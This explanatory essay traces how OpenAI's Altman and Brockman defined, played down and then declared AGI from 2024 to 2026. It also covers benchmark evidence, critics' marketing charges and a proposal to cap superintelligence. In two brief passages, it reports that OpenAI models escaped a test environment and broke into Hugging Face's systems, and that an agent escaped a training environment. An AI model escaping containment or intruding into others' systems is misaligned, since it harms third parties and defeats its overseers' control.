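Current systems clearly pass Levels 1 and 2. GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and nearly 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a math benchmark. Models that do well on GDPval also exceed the draft paper's version of Level 2, because GDPval's tasks take an expert far longer than an hour.

The evidence for Level 4 is strong and comes mostly from mathematics and physics. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

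GPT-6 Astra contributed to new results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that number to 240. With Astra's help it fell to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

Helping with a proof satisfies OpenAI's milder wording, "aid in invention". Proving an open conjecture also satisfies the stricter wording, because the system produced something new that people had looked for and not found. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more modest comparison when he described Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space.

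Level 3 is harder to judge than Level 4, although it is supposed to come earlier. At least one system has worked productively for days on a mathematics problem, producing the quantum proof on the third day of a run. In ordinary office work, Epoch's results suggest that a user who left an agent alone for several days would have a lot to fix afterward. AI therefore reached Level 4 in some fields while it was still unreliable at Level 3 in others, and a single number for its current level would hide this difference.

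No system in these tests comes close to Level 5. Epoch's experiment is a small version of the Level 5 test, since it tested whether AI could do the work of an actual organization. The models could not yet take over most of the individual tasks.

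## What have Altman and Brockman said AGI means, and have they said it is here?

Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived, but he did not formally declare it on OpenAI's behalf. A month later, Epoch found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't yet do the work of Epoch's employees. In the two years before Brockman's statement, he and Sam Altman had also called AGI vague, close, already past and less important than people expect. Altman had taken back one claim within days.

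### Altman plays AGI down

In December 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman at the New York Times DealBook Summit. Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". He expected little to change in the first couple of years, because society has a lot of inertia, but thought that perhaps a great deal would change after that. He also expected many of the dangers OpenAI had warned about to come later, during the long period between AGI and superintelligence.

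In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath suspected that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. He found this convenient, since the Microsoft contract gave OpenAI a way out when it reached AGI, not superintelligence.

OpenAI had been using both "AGI" and "superintelligence" since at least 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, writing for OpenAI, defined superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than AGI. But they also thought that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That closely resembles the Charter definition of AGI, which gives Heath's point some support.

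Altman called AGI a "very sloppy term" in January 2025. That same month, a rumor spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Altman denied it in a post (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

The next month he gave a working definition in an essay, *Three Observations*. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" but wrote that it generally meant "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is easier to meet than the Charter definition, because the system only has to match people rather than outperform them, "many" can be fewer than "most", and the system doesn't have to be autonomous. Altman also imagined AI agents that would resemble junior colleagues in every field of knowledge work and need lots of supervision. Those agents would arguably meet his new definition, but probably not the Charter's, because of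 the supervision they would need.

He attached a footnote to the essay's first claim about AGI, that systems pointing toward it were coming into view. He wrote that his use of the term wasn't meant to change or reinterpret OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly and blamed journalists who might otherwise write something silly for clicks. But it was a sensible precaution, because lawyers could have quoted his looser definition in a dispute over the AGI clause.

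By June 2025 Altman was arguing that the definition hardly mattered. At a conference run by the data company Snowflake, he said the same person will often define AGI in different ways, according to AI Magazine (2025). He thought most people shown the current ChatGPT a few years earlier would have called it AGI "for sure". He cared much less about whether someone declared AGI in 2026 or 2028 than about progress continuing along what he called a "shockingly smooth exponential" (AI Magazine, 2025).

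In August, Altman was asked on CNBC's *Squawk Box* whether GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model, brought the world closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he answered (Newsio, 2025), because different companies and people define it differently, according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets a rethink on the AI term*. Definitions do differ, but Altman could have answered using the one in OpenAI's own Charter. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped coin the term, argued in Fortune (2025) that GPT-5 was impressive but nowhere near AGI because it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience.

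### "Whooshing by"

On the *Big Technology Podcast* in December 2025, Altman said "We built AGIs," or at least that the world was in a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought so. He proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much yet, and move on to superintelligence. Windows Central quoted the exchange in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

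Altman regretted that "we never defined" AGI and didn't want to repeat the mistake with superintelligence. He suggested calling a system superintelligent if it can do a better job as US president, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person could, even a person using AI.

The last condition makes the test very hard to pass. Suppose an executive can consult the same AI and overrule it only when she has a better idea. If she has one even occasionally, the two together will do better than the AI alone. The AI passes only when overruling it no longer helps, so the company gains nothing by keeping her in charge. This defines superintelligence clearly, but hardly anyone could test it safely, since a country can't run a controlled trial of an AI president.

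### "Basically" built, then 80% there

In February 2026 Altman told Forbes, "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that reaching AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks from the Forbes profile, which Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman* credits to Richard Nieva. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still provided for an expert panel at the time, so a literal claim would have raised the question of whether OpenAI meant to use it.

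Around the start of April, Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI had already been achieved. According to *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026), Huang used AGI to mean an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia.

In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman put himself at "70-80% there". He called current AI "very jagged", superhuman at writing code but still unable to do some basic things people can. By his definition, AGI would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. He expected to reach AGI within a couple of years. He also said that deciding where to draw the line was more a "vibe" than science, so his percentage is best read as a rough impression.

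The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the whole approach in a talk that Buntz contrasted with Brockman's estimate. Marcus argued that language models are flawed imitators that often fail on problems unlike those they trained on, and that researchers had been promising him a fix for 25 years. His examples included image models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant. Such mistakes are good evidence of jaggedness, but they don't rule out removing it with more training, and AI has since done original work in mathematics.

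In coverage of Musk's lawsuit, TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* reported that Brockman said the models were smart and capable but still short of AGI because they were "not fully connected to the world".

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast in July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Singularity" usually means a point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer foresee what comes next. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, argued that the term has a precise meaning and that Altman was wrong. In August, Altman made a more limited forecast, telling TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI.

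### The Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman made several statements about AGI that differ in strength.

Brockman's strongest statement that AGI is here was a personal opinion. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he left users to judge for themselves whether Astra qualified.

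He was more cautious about whether the "AGI era" had begun, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and reasonable for people to call Astra the first AGI if they wanted to. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He also guessed that in a few years people would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra.

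A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Without saying yes, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quoted this answer from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. But Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Axios attributed those words to OpenAI in its headline.

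Brockman had been less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the announcement. He said the world was "into the AGI era now", but that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the model before it or the one after it. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman called the method a detail. He cared more about whether the system "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", by learning from its users and adapting to their needs.

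Earlier in the conversation, he had praised Alan Turing for replacing a vague question about machine intelligence with a test people could run. His own description of AGI doesn't provide such a test, because people expect different things from "a real AI".

Brockman's change of mind since April makes some sense. He had complained that AI wasn't connected to the world, and Astra's main new ability was using a computer as a person does, through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Until then, developers had to write a separate connector for each program an AI used, and many programs didn't allow one. Astra could fill out forms, work in spreadsheets and lay out circuit boards in engineering software.

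Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar problems, when OpenAI gave it extra software tools. With the standard tools it scored 66%, Forlini reported. That was far above the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous best model, and above the 48% that TechRepublic gave for the average human tester. But Nvidia had just reached 100% by adding memory and tools to an Anthropic model that scored about 30% without them, so a near-perfect score depends heavily on the tools.

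None of this shows that Astra could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which was Brockman's standard in April. TechRepublic thought it odd that OpenAI had left out GDPval, its own test of paid work. Epoch's later results suggest that Brockman spoke too soon.

### Which remarks conflict?

| Claim | Altman | Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| The term is vague | January, February, June, August and December 2025 | April and September 2026 |
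| AGI is near | December 2024, February and August 2026 | April 2026 |
| AGI is already here | December 2025, and February 2026 until he took it back | September 2026, as a personal belief |
| AGI matters less than people expect | December 2024, June and December 2025 | None of the remarks above |

Most of these claims are compatible. The threshold for AGI can be both vague and close, and OpenAI could have crossed it between April and September. AGI could also matter little at first and a great deal later, as Altman predicted in 2024. His talk of a singularity 19 months after that prediction is harder to reconcile with a slow start, though he may have thought the slow part was over.

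Altman's dates for AGI conflict. In December 2025 he said "we built AGIs", but he has also forecast AGI for the end of 2026. The most charitable explanation is that in December he was proposing a way of talking that would end arguments about AGI, and that he always thought AGI was "close, but not yet". That fits his retraction in February, but "we built AGIs" is an odd way to word such a proposal.

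He was also wrong that "we never defined" AGI, since the Charter had done so in 2018.

### Is "AGI" just marketing?

After the Astra briefing, Siegler wrote that AGI had become "a marketing term" that OpenAI had no reason to avoid. He was still disappointed, because nothing would change overnight and a grand announcement would feed the backlash against AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* noted that OpenAI was preparing to go public and reportedly hoped for a valuation above $1 trillion. It accused the company of dismissing the term while rivals were ahead and reviving it for its own product.

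Gizmodo weakens its case by misdating Altman's remark that AGI is "not a super useful term." It places the remark in 2026, but he made it in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5 had somewhat disappointed the public. If he had a commercial motive, it was more likely a wish to lower expectations of GPT-5.

Other critics have suggested different motives. Heath thought that a low bar for AGI would help OpenAI escape its deal with Microsoft. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that dropping the term would help the company "steer clear of regulation", a remark that Enlightened Spectator repeated. Each explanation is plausible, but together they would make almost anything Altman said about AGI look self-serving. The simplest evidence for the marketing charge is that Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at a product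 launch without giving them a definition.

Huang, who is outside OpenAI, made the same claim on September 6, posting "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester thought Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also that several of the abilities Marcus now demanded of AGI looked more like superintelligence. ACS reported that other AI experts also doubted Brockman's claim.

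Altman and Brockman's best defense is that AI improves gradually, so there is no natural point at which it becomes AGI. They are probably right, and this explains why nobody can name the day AGI arrived. But people often set useful thresholds for gradual changes, such as the legal age of adulthood. OpenAI could have chosen a test, published a passing score and reported how Astra did.

### The turn to superintelligence

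OpenAI still states its mission in terms of AGI, for instance in *Built for broad benefit*, its page of commitments. But its leaders increasingly use "superintelligence" when they discuss what comes next. In the principles he published in April 2026, Altman warned that a few companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and said he would rather see power spread among many people. TechRadar found those principles much softer in tone than an earlier text in which he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence.

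On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed restricting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to restrict it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

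They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted every leading developer to make the same commitment, so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

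To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The score is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. If it gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity over those words is

√(2 × 8) = 4

which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

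Perplexity is much more exact than anything in the Charter. Developers can calculate it with little compute and use it to compare models, as long as they use the same text and count words in the same way. But it doesn't measure a model "relative to people", which is what the limits are supposed to do. Developers couldn't tell from a perplexity of 4 whether a model could run a company better than an executive who has AI to help, the test Altman had suggested a year earlier. Someone would have to work out which abilities each score corresponds to, and the answer might change as developers found better ways to use the same model.

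Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not set a number, and Constantin noted that they also hadn't specified who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They thought society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if he, the head of a leading AI company, could do nothing about it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because requiring developers to prove their safeguards before each step could slow them down considerably, but companies can't comply until someone sets the threshold.
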